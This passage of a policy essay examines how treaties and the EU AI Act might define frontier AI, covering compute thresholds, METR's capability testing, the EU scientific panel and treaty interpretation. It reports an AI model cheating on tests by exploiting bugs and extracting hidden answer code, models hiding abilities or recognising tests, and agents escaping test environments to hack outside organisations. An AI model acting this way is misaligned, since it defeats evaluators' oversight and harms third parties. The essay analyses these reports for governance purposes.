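A capability threshold avoids much of this trouble by measuring what governments worry about. If a model can carry out a cyberattack of a given difficulty, it is above the threshold however little compute its developer used. Evaluators apply the threshold by giving the model a set of tasks and scoring the results, but it is hard to produce a score that other evaluators would accept.

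METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, estimates a model's "50 per cent time horizon", the length of software task that the model completes successfully half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. It is not how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same standard agent software. METR counted exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task had ruled out as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

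METR's result depended on what it did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Above a 24-hour line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range | Yes |

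A treaty with a 24-hour threshold would therefore cover GPT-5.6 Sol under two scoring rules and exclude it under METR's usual one. Even the result under the usual rule is uncertain, because its confidence interval includes 24 hours. METR considered none of the three numbers robust, but it still assessed the model's danger, concluding from other test scores and the general trend that the model could not fully automate AI research. That seems a reasonable way for experts to advise a government, but a developer facing a legal duty would be entitled to ask which number had decided the case.

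A treaty could remove one source of dispute by adopting METR's standard rule, but the right rule depends on the purpose of the test. A test of whether a model can do honest software work should count cheating as failure. If the concern is hacking, a model that exploits a flaw to find hidden information may matter a good deal, since this is close to what a hacker does.

The United Nations Panel's July report lists further problems with testing. Models can memorise published answers during training, so evaluators increasingly keep their questions private. Many tests have also become too easy. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the best models answered 36 per cent correctly in 2023 and now answer around 95 per cent, which leaves little room to distinguish between the most capable models. Some models deceive people about what they know or plan, and some may recognise when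 they are being tested. The members warn that a model could then hide a dangerous ability, whether on a person's instructions or by its own choice. Agents are even harder to assess, and groups of them may collude or come into conflict.

Cheating tends to make a model look more capable than it is, while hiding an ability makes it look less capable, so evaluators cannot correct for both by adding a safety margin on one side. A legal threshold would also give developers more reason to hide abilities, since a developer that now advertises a high score might prefer a low one if the high score brought inspections.

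The Panel also found that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. METR's evaluation was unusually open, but it depended on OpenAI for access, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of this review, but that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information.

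One remedy for unreliable single tests is to combine many. In 2025, Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks (standardised sets of test questions). They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and that it scores 50 per cent when the two are equal. Fitting all the scores together puts every model on one scale, including models that were never tested on the same benchmark. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

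A score combining several benchmarks would be harder to distort with one badly scored test. But a single scale hides differences that may matter for a safety rule. Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images. The choice of benchmarks also affects the score, so whoever chose them would partly decide which models were covered. Splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty, for example, makes its questions count roughly twice as much.

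Capability tests also come late. Evaluators can test an early version, but they cannot test the finished model until the developer has trained it and perhaps begun to use it internally. Heim and Koessler therefore propose that training runs above a compute threshold trigger notification and testing, and that the test results determine which safeguards the developer needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports the same two-step approach. But nobody would test a dangerous model that fell below the compute threshold.

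### Ranks and named lists

A rank measure covers whichever models are nearest the top at the time. The Bletchley Declaration's comparison with the "most advanced models" is a loose version. Epoch AI uses a stricter one in its database, where a frontier model is one that ranked among the top five by training compute when it was released. In its projections, Epoch AI also counts models with more than 10 per cent of the compute of the largest training run. If Grok 4 is the largest at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the cutoff is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and both GPT-4 and the 400-billion-parameter example fall below it.

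A threshold based on rank, such as the top five models, keeps up with the field without anyone amending a number. But a government cannot rank a model without figures for every rival, including models that foreign companies keep secret. The order also depends on what is measured. GPT-4.5 probably ranks above GPT-5 by training compute but below it by capability. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other, while the frontier advanced by about 0.55 units a year. The difference between fifth and sixth place could easily be smaller than the error in the scores. A top-five rule would also exclude the sixth-best model even if it could help someone make a pathogen.

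A named list gives the most certainty on the day that states agree to it. Experts can add a model for reasons that no formula captures. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, for instance, includes OpenAI's o1 and o3 without a compute figure, because OpenAI had the computing resources and probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. Drug and chemical weapons treaties also use lists, but a chemical's molecular structure stays the same, whereas a developer can change a model every few weeks under the same name or give an unchanged model a new name. Inspectors would need access to the parameters to detect either. Experts also can't list a model they don't know about, so a company could use a powerful model internally for months before it was added. Each addition would single out a company, and its home government might well object.

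### Four hard cases

The measures diverge most on models that are unusual in some way. The table assumes that each rule says nothing special about the case.

| Case | Training compute | Tested capability | Rank | Named list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaken former leader, such as GPT-4 | Covered at 10²⁵, not at 10²⁶ | Covered if it was before and the line has not moved | Not covered, unless rank at release counts | Covered until someone removes it |
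| Fine-tuned copy of a covered model | Depends on whether the original's compute counts | Needs a new test | Depends on whether it is a separate model | Unclear |
| Narrow biology model | Probably not covered | Covered only if the tests include biology | Probably not covered | Covered if named |
| Agent built from several smaller models | Not covered if each model is below the line | Covered only if evaluators test the whole agent | No obvious ranking | Not covered unless named |

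A compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would keep GPT-4 under supervision but probably exempt OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025 that is much more capable. Epoch AI thinks o3-mini probably used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and Ho and colleagues give it a capability score of 2.29, against 1.60 for GPT-4. Removing GPT-4 from supervision would be sensible if the aim is to supervise the most capable models. It would be harder to justify if GPT-4 had a specific dangerous ability, though the case for supervising it would weaken once many other models had the same ability.

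Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually for a particular use. Heim and Koessler report that it normally takes about 1 per cent of the pre-training compute, and at most about 14 per cent in the large models they knew of. They would count pre-training alone, partly because downstream developers fine-tune the same model many times and nobody could measure every instance. For the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP example, 1 per cent is 3.6 × 10²³. If only this new compute counts, every copy falls below the threshold, but adding the original's compute would cover thousands of harmless copies. The UN Panel notes that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, so a copy made with little compute can be more dangerous than the original. A drafter might cover only copies whose risks have changed, but someone would then have to assess them.

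A single compute threshold fails most clearly for biology models. Epoch AI searched for biology models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and found none that developers had disclosed, yet a model trained on genetic sequences with far less compute might help design a pathogen. The California report notes more generally that models for different kinds of data use vastly different amounts of compute. Executive Order 14110 addressed this by setting a separate threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. Separate thresholds are workable, but drafters have to know in advance which narrow fields are dangerous.

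Adding up training compute does not help measure the ability of an agent that combines several models. Five models trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP each have a total of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but sharing a task does not make them equivalent to one large model. Their joint ability depends on their tools, their instructions and how long they run. Evaluators can test the finished combination, but a user can change it soon after.

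### The precedent of computer exports

Governments have tried to control a fast-improving technology with a performance figure before. The United States restricted exports of powerful computers because buyers could use them to design weapons. It measured their performance in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. At the start of 1999, an exporter needed a licence to sell a civilian buyer in China or Russia a computer above 7,000 MTOPS. By 2002, several increases had raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS. In 2006 the government replaced the measure, partly because it worked poorly for machines built from many ordinary processors.

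Officials raised the limits mainly because common business computers had reached them, and licensing every sale of those computers was impractical. A 10,000-MTOPS machine was no less useful to a weapons designer in 2002 than in 1999. The new limits reflected what the government could still control and what the controls cost American exporters.

AI regulators could face the same pressure if more than 200 models pass 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. Raising the threshold would be riskier for them, however, because a given amount of training compute produces a more capable model each year. Some of the exempted models would be more capable than any model covered when the threshold was set.

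### Is the level of a threshold a scientific finding?

There is a respectable case for letting experts set the threshold. Suppose researchers ask novices to attempt the steps of making a pathogen in a safe laboratory exercise, some with help from an AI model and some without. They find that models scoring below 60 on a biology test make no difference, while models scoring above 70 triple the success rate. Where that jump occurs is an empirical fact, and a minister who placed it at 90 would be wrong. Experts could also estimate how much compute developers currently need to reach that score. Leaving the figure to experts would protect it from pressure by governments whose own companies have a model just above the proposed threshold.

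Those who see the threshold as a judgement about acceptable risk reply that the experiment does not determine how much risk to accept. Suppose a lower threshold requires tests on 60 models a year and misses one dangerous model a decade, while a higher one requires tests on ten and misses three. Scientists could in principle supply all four numbers, but the numbers would not determine how many unnecessary tests are worth imposing to catch one more dangerous model. A country with many developers and a country with a weak health system might accept every figure and still disagree about this. Heim and Koessler describe the same trade-off when they warn that a low compute threshold covers too many models and a high one too few.

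*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major regulatory framework has defined "acceptable risk" in measurable terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* distinguishes risk thresholds, which concern how much harm is tolerable, from capability and compute thresholds, which indicate risk only indirectly. It argues that compute should not decide whether a risk is acceptable. On this view, a panel that announced a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP without stating an acceptable level of risk would be making the political choice of how much risk to accept, even if its members didn't realise it.

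The second view is more convincing about where to set the threshold. Even a sharp jump in the biology experiment would show only where risk rises quickly. A government might reasonably want a lower threshold as a margin for error, or a higher one if other safeguards were good. Current evidence is also much less clear than the results of the imaginary experiment, so choosing any figure involves deciding who should bear the consequences if it is wrong.

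But the first view is right about many of the underlying questions. It is for experts to determine whether a model helps novices, how much compute went into it and how reliable a test is. If governments first said what risk they would accept, a panel could work out the corresponding test score, and its answer would be largely scientific. The panel would still have to make some judgements, as METR's choice about cheating shows. METR handled this well by publishing the result under each rule, so readers can see how much the choice affects it.

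A state may object to a panel's threshold because it believes the model cannot do what the panel claims. Better tests might settle that disagreement. But if the state accepts the test results and thinks the panel is too cautious, no further experiment will show which of them is right.

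## The European Union's scientific panel and its compute threshold

The European Union already has a scientific panel linked to a compute threshold with legal consequences. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that present "systemic risk", and a model usually qualifies because its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act is EU legislation, not an ordinary treaty. In the Union's founding treaties, the 27 member states agreed that the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, may pass laws that bind all of them, often by majority vote, including states whose governments voted against.

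The member states and the European Commission, the EU's executive, jointly enforce the AI Act (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). The Commission supervises developers of general-purpose models itself, through a department called the AI Office.

### From the threshold to a classification

The Act starts from an idea much like the Bletchley Declaration's. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model presents systemic risk if it is one of the most advanced "at that point in time" or has an equivalent impact. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model is classified as presenting systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators establish with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. To make this usable, legislators added a legal presumption that a model has these capabilities if its total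 training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

A model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to belong to the class unless its developer presents evidence that overturns the presumption. DeepSeek-V3, trained with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is not presumed to belong, but the Commission can still include such a model because of its capabilities. This makes up for some of the weaknesses of compute as a measure, though someone has to examine each disputed model.

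The developer has to act first, by notifying the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 52*. The law firm Pinsent Masons highlights a point from the Act's preamble that developers usually know early, because they allocate computing resources before training starts. A company that commits in January to a training run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore have to notify the Commission within two weeks, perhaps months before it has a finished model.

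With its notification, the company may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models require the company to base this argument on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). That could be difficult for a model still in training. If the arguments are too weak, the Commission must reject them, and the model remains classified as presenting systemic risk. Article 52 does not provide for suspending the company's duties in the meantime, so a company that disputes its classification would be unwise to wait for the Commission's decision before complying.

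According to the summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these duties include assessing and reducing the model's risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists the maximum fine as 3 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can also designate a model that does not meet the compute threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of parameters, the size of the training data and the number of registered users. Because the number of users measures reach, a moderately capable model with very many users could be classed with the most powerful ones. Systemic risk is therefore a slightly different category from frontier AI, and a treaty drafter who wanted to cover only frontier AI would have to leave out the user criterion.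 The company behind a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and objective reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the class and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

The 2025 guidelines also set a lower threshold. According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language. A developer therefore has some duties above 10²³ FLOP and many more above 10²⁵, a hundred times higher. Technology's Legal Edge adds that a smaller, more efficient variant still counts as general-purpose if the larger model it came from met the test. This partly addresses the problem of distilled models, but only for the lower category. The guidelines are the Commission's reading of the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice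 has the final word if a company disagrees.

### The panel and its alerts

The Act provides for a scientific panel to support the AI Office, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. The panel may have up to 60 members, who serve in their personal capacity for renewable two-year terms. They must be independent of AI developers and publish declarations of interests. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, which are also in the single market, with no more than three from any one of these countries.

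The rules do more to protect the panel from companies than from the Commission. The Commission selects the members and appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, run the secretariat. The panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its rules of procedure.

The panel's members advise on which models present systemic risk and help develop ways of testing them. They did not set the 10²⁵ threshold and cannot change it, nor can they put a model on the Commission's list. Their strongest formal power is to send the AI Office a qualified alert. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 90*, the panel may do this if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for systemic risk. An alert must give the facts and the reasons, and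 a majority of members must approve it, or 31 votes on a full panel of 60.

Under Article 90 of the Act, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, so it can choose whether to act. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* reproduces a passage from the Act's preamble in which alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". The preamble helps lawyers interpret an article but cannot override it.

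The implementing regulation limits that choice a little. The AI Office must evaluate every alert and decide within two weeks whether to demand information, evaluate the model or ask the developer to take measures such as reducing a risk. If it chooses none of these, it closes the alert. An alert therefore obliges the Commission to reach a decision but does not determine what it decides. The deadline is also flexible, because the two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the AI Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides.

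The AI Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information about a model, but the regulation does not require reasons for closing an alert, so the panel might not learn why an alert failed. Designating a model after an alert would bring a model below the compute threshold into the class, but the regulation sets no deadline for doing so.

To write a convincing alert, the members may need information that only the developer has. A third of them, or 20 on a full panel, can authorise a colleague to ask the Commission to demand it. The AI Office may refuse a request it considers unnecessary or disproportionate. This leaves the panel partly dependent on the institution it is supposed to alert, though members can also gather evidence themselves and prepare an alert on their own initiative.

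| Step | Who advises | Who decides | Whom the decision binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the threshold into the Act | Commission, as the proposer of EU laws | Parliament and Council | Developers that sell in the EU, and all member states |
| Disputing a classification | Developer argues its case; the panel may advise | Commission | The developer |
| Designating a model | Panel, through an alert or other advice | Commission | The developer |
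| Responding to an alert | Panel, by majority vote | AI Office | The AI Office must respond; the developer must comply with any formal demand |
| Changing the threshold | Experts from the member states; the panel may advise | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Developers that sell in the EU, and all member states |

This table lists no binding decisions by the panel. At most, the panel can require the AI Office to respond to an alert.

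### Changing the 10²⁵ figure

The Commission can change the compute threshold by a delegated act, a measure that amends limited parts of a law using power that Parliament and the Council have given it. Article 51 requires it to do so "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of what might require a change, but does not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall in response.

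The phrase "state of the art" suggests that the threshold should rise with the leading models, as does the Commission's 2024 explanation that it was meant to capture the most advanced ones. That year the Commission also wrote that only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk. By Epoch AI's estimates, more than 30 models had reached the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the middle of 2025, and few of them are still among the most advanced. There is a decent case that the threshold is now too low for its stated purpose, but the Commission decides when a change is necessary, and it has not made one.

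Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts named by the member states, and it then notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time. The act enters into force only if neither objects within three months, a period that can be extended by another three, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*. If the Commission adopted a new threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP on 1 March, Parliament and the Council would have until 1 June to block it, or until 1 September with the extension.

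The European Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's delegated power at any time, according to Mishcon de Reya's copy of Article 97. The delegation runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically unless either institution opposes this, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 97*.

A member state that dislikes the new threshold cannot block it alone, or even with several others. Under the EU's founding treaties, the Council can block a delegated act only by a qualified majority, meaning a large majority of the member states that also represents most of the EU's population. Parliament can block one only by a majority of all its members. A government that objects gains no exemption for its own companies. It could ask the Court of Justice to annul the act, but it would have to show that the Commission had broken the law, not just that another number would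 be wiser.

Article 51 does not require the Commission to consult the scientific panel about the compute threshold. The Commission could legally change the threshold against the advice of all 60 members, if Parliament and the Council allowed it.

The founding treaties allow legislators to delegate only the "non-essential elements" of a law. By letting the Commission update the compute threshold, EU lawmakers treated it as non-essential, even though it largely determines which companies have the duties. Setting a threshold involves a judgement about acceptable risk, so giving elected politicians and national ministers a veto makes the delegation easier to defend. Other changes, such as new duties for developers, need ordinary legislation. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, amended the Act in this way and left the threshold at 10²⁵.

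### How far the EU has used the system

The panel started later than the Commission had planned. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could use its full enforcement powers. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models during that year. But the Commission didn't appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, so nobody could issue alerts for the first ten months.

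The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, from Ireland, as chair. According to the nationalities listed in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, 11 of the 60 members come from outside the EU and its three single-market neighbours, including two Americans, two Britons and a Chinese national. One of the two Canadians is Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN Panel. Whether a similar group of people has a formal role in enforcement can therefore depend on the panel's mandate.

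The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and it first used them on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It sent some developers formal questions about safety, security and independent testing, and asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Developers must answer such requests, and the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient.

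The panel became involved after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and hacked outside organisations. It held a special meeting on 9 October and then contributed questions to the Commission's requests for information to both companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

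The Commission's accounts of the panel's work up to 25 November 2026 mention no qualified alert and no designation. This doesn't show that the panel lacks influence. The Commission was already investigating, so an alert would have added little, and the panel could contribute questions more quickly. An alert could also have been kept confidential. But the public record contains no test of the parts of the procedure that matter most for a treaty, such as what happens when the panel wants action and the Commission does not.

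The Commission was investigating whether the companies involved in the incidents had met their obligations, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market, and a model still under test in an American laboratory may not be on any market. But the duty to notify can arise before a model is finished, which suggests that lawmakers meant the Act to cover some of what happens before release. Under either reading, a model far above 10²⁵ FLOP can still fall outside the law because of a different clause.

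The system also depends heavily on what developers report. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several civil society groups complained that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results, and to follow up its questions with evaluations, fines or removal from the market where necessary. Without such checks, a company that understated its training compute might avoid the presumption, and the panel might have no reason to suspect it.

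### The EU model without the EU's institutions

Suppose 30 states copied the threshold, the notification duty and the alerts into a treaty. A developer in one of them then trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the treaty's scientific panel warns that the model is as dangerous as others above the 10²⁵ threshold. In the EU, the Commission could designate the model even if the developer's home government objected. The developer could challenge the decision in the EU's courts, whose judgment would be final.

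The 30 states have no equivalent of the Commission. The developer's home government could decide, but it may want to protect an important company. All the parties could decide together, but they might meet only once a year, and the home government would be one of them. The states could let the panel decide, which would give the scientists more power than the EU has given its own. If the home government ignored the warning, the others could complain, but no international court could hear the case unless that government had accepted the court's authority.

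Changing the figure would be harder still in an ordinary treaty, where an amendment binds only the states that accept it. A new threshold of 10²⁶ could apply to some parties while the old one still applied to others. In the Union, a change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, because the member states accepted majority decisions when they joined.

A treaty could still use parts of the procedure. It could state the threshold's purpose, presume that a model above a certain amount of compute is covered, and leave it to the developer or its home state to show otherwise. It could also require a government to answer a panel's alert within two weeks and publish its reasons, while leaving it free to disagree with the panel. EU law requires less than this of the AI Office.

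The Act already affects American developers without the consent of the United States, and other large markets could adopt the same threshold in their own laws without waiting for a treaty. But the Act places no obligations on the US government, and American officials do not have to apply the 10²⁵ threshold to a model that a company uses only in the United States. This gap is serious for a government worried about an accident in a foreign laboratory.

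The Commission seems to accept that its own law is not enough. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president responsible for technology, has promised to keep seeking an international agreement despite US resistance, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, and the EU is pursuing the idea through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Its negotiators can offer other governments the 10²⁵ threshold and a tested way to organise a panel's work, but not the arrangement that makes a new threshold binding on a member state that opposes it, because that depends on the EU's founding treaties.

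## The default rule for expert interpretations a state has not accepted

Unlike the EU's founding treaties, most treaties do not oblige a state to accept a threshold that it voted against. Suppose a state has ratified a treaty under which developers must test "frontier AI" before release, and the text does not define the term. A scientific panel then announces that frontier AI means any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The state disagrees, and argues from three premises that the announcement does not bind it:

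1. A state has treaty obligations only if it has consented to them.
2. The panel is not a party to the treaty and cannot consent on a state's behalf.
3. The treaty gives the panel's interpretation no legal effect.

If all three are true, the panel's interpretation does not bind the state. This default rule is sound, but it protects a government less than it may appear to, because a state that is free to reject the panel's definition is still bound by the treaty's words.

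### Testing the premises

The first premise comes from the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Under Articles 34 and 35, a state outside the treaty acquires obligations under it only if it consents in writing.

States have some obligations that they never accepted one by one. Customary international law consists of unwritten rules that arise when states generally follow a practice and believe that the law requires it. These rules also bind states that said nothing while the rules were forming. A rule about frontier AI could develop this way, but governments have used compute thresholds for only a few years, and most have never used one. The UN Security Council can also bind every UN member, because members accepted this in the UN Charter, but China and the United States can each veto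 its decisions.

A more important qualification is that a state consents to the treaty's text, which may not mean what its officials think it means. Suppose the state's leading company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that beats every rival on every benchmark. The state may be right that the panel's figure of 10²⁵ FLOP has no legal force. It would still breach the treaty by letting the company skip the test the treaty requires for frontier AI, because this model is frontier AI on any reasonable reading.

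The second premise is hard to dispute, but the parties can adopt a panel's interpretation as their own, even without a formal vote. The third premise depends on the treaty. In some treaties, states agree in advance that an outside body's decisions will have legal effect, so the argument fails. A treaty may also require parties to take a panel's findings into account, but they can still reach a different conclusion.

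If states have not accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, there is often nobody to settle their dispute. Each government then applies its own interpretation, and the others can protest, negotiate or retaliate, at the risk of being wrong themselves. The rules of interpretation still matter because they determine which claims other governments will take seriously.

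### How lawyers interpret an undefined term

Article 31 of the Vienna Convention sets out the general rule that interpreters must read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The Court considers these elements together, without ranking them.

For "frontier AI", a lawyer would start with how people used the expression when the states concluded the treaty. Scientific reports are useful evidence of this, and most would suggest that it meant the most capable general-purpose models. The context includes the treaty's other articles, its preamble and its annexes. If another article requires parties to publish a yearly list of "the five leading frontier models", the term must cover more than five models. The treaty's purpose might widen the term. If the treaty is meant to prevent catastrophic accidents, there is a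 decent argument for including a model that is no longer among the leaders but still has the dangerous ability that worried the negotiators.

Under Article 31(4), interpreters must also give a term a special meaning if the parties intended one, and whoever claims this has to prove it. A panel's definition could qualify if the negotiating records showed that delegates had it in front of them and chose the term for that reason. A definition that the panel published five years later could not show what the delegates had intended.

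The panel's supporters can reasonably reply that the meaning of "frontier" obviously changes over time. In 2009, in a river dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the Court interpreted a right of navigation "for purposes of commerce" in an 1858 treaty. It held that the right covered carrying tourists, although nobody in 1858 had tourism in mind. When parties use a generic term in a treaty of unlimited duration, the Court presumes that they expected its meaning to evolve. "Frontier AI" fits this description better than "commerce" does. A state would therefore struggle to argue that the term's meaning was fixed at signature, and current expert usage would be relevant. But the 2009 judgment does not give experts the authority to decide what the term now means. A court would decide that itself, after hearing from both sides.

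Article 31(3) requires interpreters to take into account any subsequent agreement between the parties about the treaty's interpretation or application, and any subsequent practice in applying it that establishes such an agreement. In his second report on the subject for the UN's International Law Commission, Georg Nolte explained that the Commission's early drafts treated both as "authentic means of interpretation". Both are authentic because they come from the parties who made the treaty, so a panel's statements do not qualify.

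Article 32 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* allows interpreters to use supplementary means, such as the drafting history, to confirm a meaning or to find one if the general rule leaves the text ambiguous, obscure or absurd. They may also consider practice that only some of the parties follow. The majority's practice can therefore still affect a state that disagrees with it, though it carries much less weight than an agreement of all the parties.

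### When silence counts as acceptance

Few governments formally accept or reject every interpretation they receive. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018) are the most useful guide to the legal effect of their silence. The Commission consists of 34 lawyers whom the General Assembly elects to help develop and codify international law. Like a scientific panel, it cannot bind states, but its conclusions are influential because courts and governments find them persuasive.

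Conclusion 10 requires a common understanding that the parties are aware of and accept, so it is not enough for their views to happen to coincide. The understanding need not be legally binding to count in interpretation, and not every party has to be active in forming it. A party's silence may amount to acceptance "when the circumstances call for some reaction".

The classic example is the Temple of Preah Vihear case, which the Court decided in 1962. In 1904, Siam (now Thailand) and France, which then ruled Cambodia, agreed that their border along a mountain range would follow the watershed. At Siam's request, French survey officers drew maps, one of which put the temple on the Cambodian side. Thailand later argued that the true watershed put it on the Thai side. The Court accepted that the map was not binding when the officers produced it. But Siam received the maps in 1908, distributed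 them and asked for more copies, and its government did not object to the line for decades. The Court held that Siam had accepted the line and that the temple therefore belonged to Cambodia.

The surveyors were technical experts, and their work bound Siam only because of how its government reacted. But the circumstances were unusually clear, because Siam had asked for the maps, they concerned its own territory, and France had sent them to it directly. A general report on AI that reaches 193 governments on the same day is a very different case.

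Under Conclusion 11, the legal effect of a decision by a conference of the parties depends first on the treaty and the conference's rules of procedure. A decision may embody a subsequent agreement if it expresses "agreement in substance" on how to interpret the treaty, whatever procedure the parties used to adopt it. Consensus, which usually means that no delegation formally objected, is therefore good evidence of agreement but not proof. At the Cancún climate conference in 2010, the chair declared a consensus while Bolivia's delegate was objecting. The decisions stood as acts of the conference, but it would have been difficult to claim later that Bolivia had agreed to any interpretation in them.

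Suppose 60 states are parties to the testing treaty, and its text gives the panel no role. If the panel recommends 10²⁵ FLOP and one party objects, the strength of that objection depends on what happens after the recommendation.

| What happens after the panel's announcement | Position of a party that objects |
|---|---|
| The parties do nothing | The figure is expert evidence of what "frontier AI" means, and the party can answer it with other evidence |
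| Fifty-nine parties apply the figure and the sixtieth protests | The parties have no agreement, but a court may consider the practice of the 59 as a supplementary means |
| All 60 apply the figure for ten years, and one then objects | The objection probably comes too late, because the party's own conduct shows agreement |
| The conference votes 59 to 1 to read the term as including models above the figure | The parties have no subsequent agreement, unless the treaty lets a majority bind everyone |
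| The conference adopts the same reading by consensus and nobody dissents | A subsequent agreement probably exists, and a court must take it into account |

Even in the last case, a court has some discretion, because it need only "take into account" the agreement as one of several elements of interpretation. The Commission also distinguishes interpreting a treaty from amending it. If the treaty itself set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, a conference could not lower it to 10²⁵ by calling the change an interpretation. It would have to use the amendment procedure.

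### Silence towards experts

Conclusion 13 has a separate rule for expert treaty bodies. The International Law Commission defines an expert treaty body as a group of experts serving in their personal capacity that is established under a treaty and is not an organ of an international organisation. One example is the Human Rights Committee, whose 18 members monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Such a body's statements may prompt the parties to reach an agreement or describe one that already exists. But no one may presume from a party's silence that it accepts the body's interpretation.

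The Commission did not presume that silence meant consent, because expert bodies issue many statements, often addressed to one country or to nobody in particular, and governments cannot be expected to answer them all. Otherwise, a state could acquire new obligations because its small foreign ministry was short of staff. The point was also controversial. In a 2008 draft, the Human Rights Committee suggested that its body of decisions counted as subsequent practice, partly because states had acquiesced in them. Several governments objected, and the committee left the claim out of the final version.

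One objection to the Commission's presumption is that it lets a government benefit from the reputation of belonging to a treaty, ignore the treaty's monitoring body for 20 years and then say it never agreed with anything the body wrote. The Commission partly addressed this concern in its commentary, accepting that a duty to cooperate under a particular treaty may require a party to respond to a statement addressed specifically to it. Failing to respond could then breach that duty, but it would not mean that the party had accepted the experts' interpretation.

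The presumption in Conclusion 13 does not apply directly to the UN's scientific panel on AI, because the Panel rests on a General Assembly resolution and not on a treaty. But the reasons for not treating silence as consent are even stronger when the experts have no treaty to interpret. If a government listens to the Panel's report at the Global Dialogue and makes no comment, nobody can sensibly claim that it has accepted a definition of frontier AI.

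### Whaling in the Antarctic

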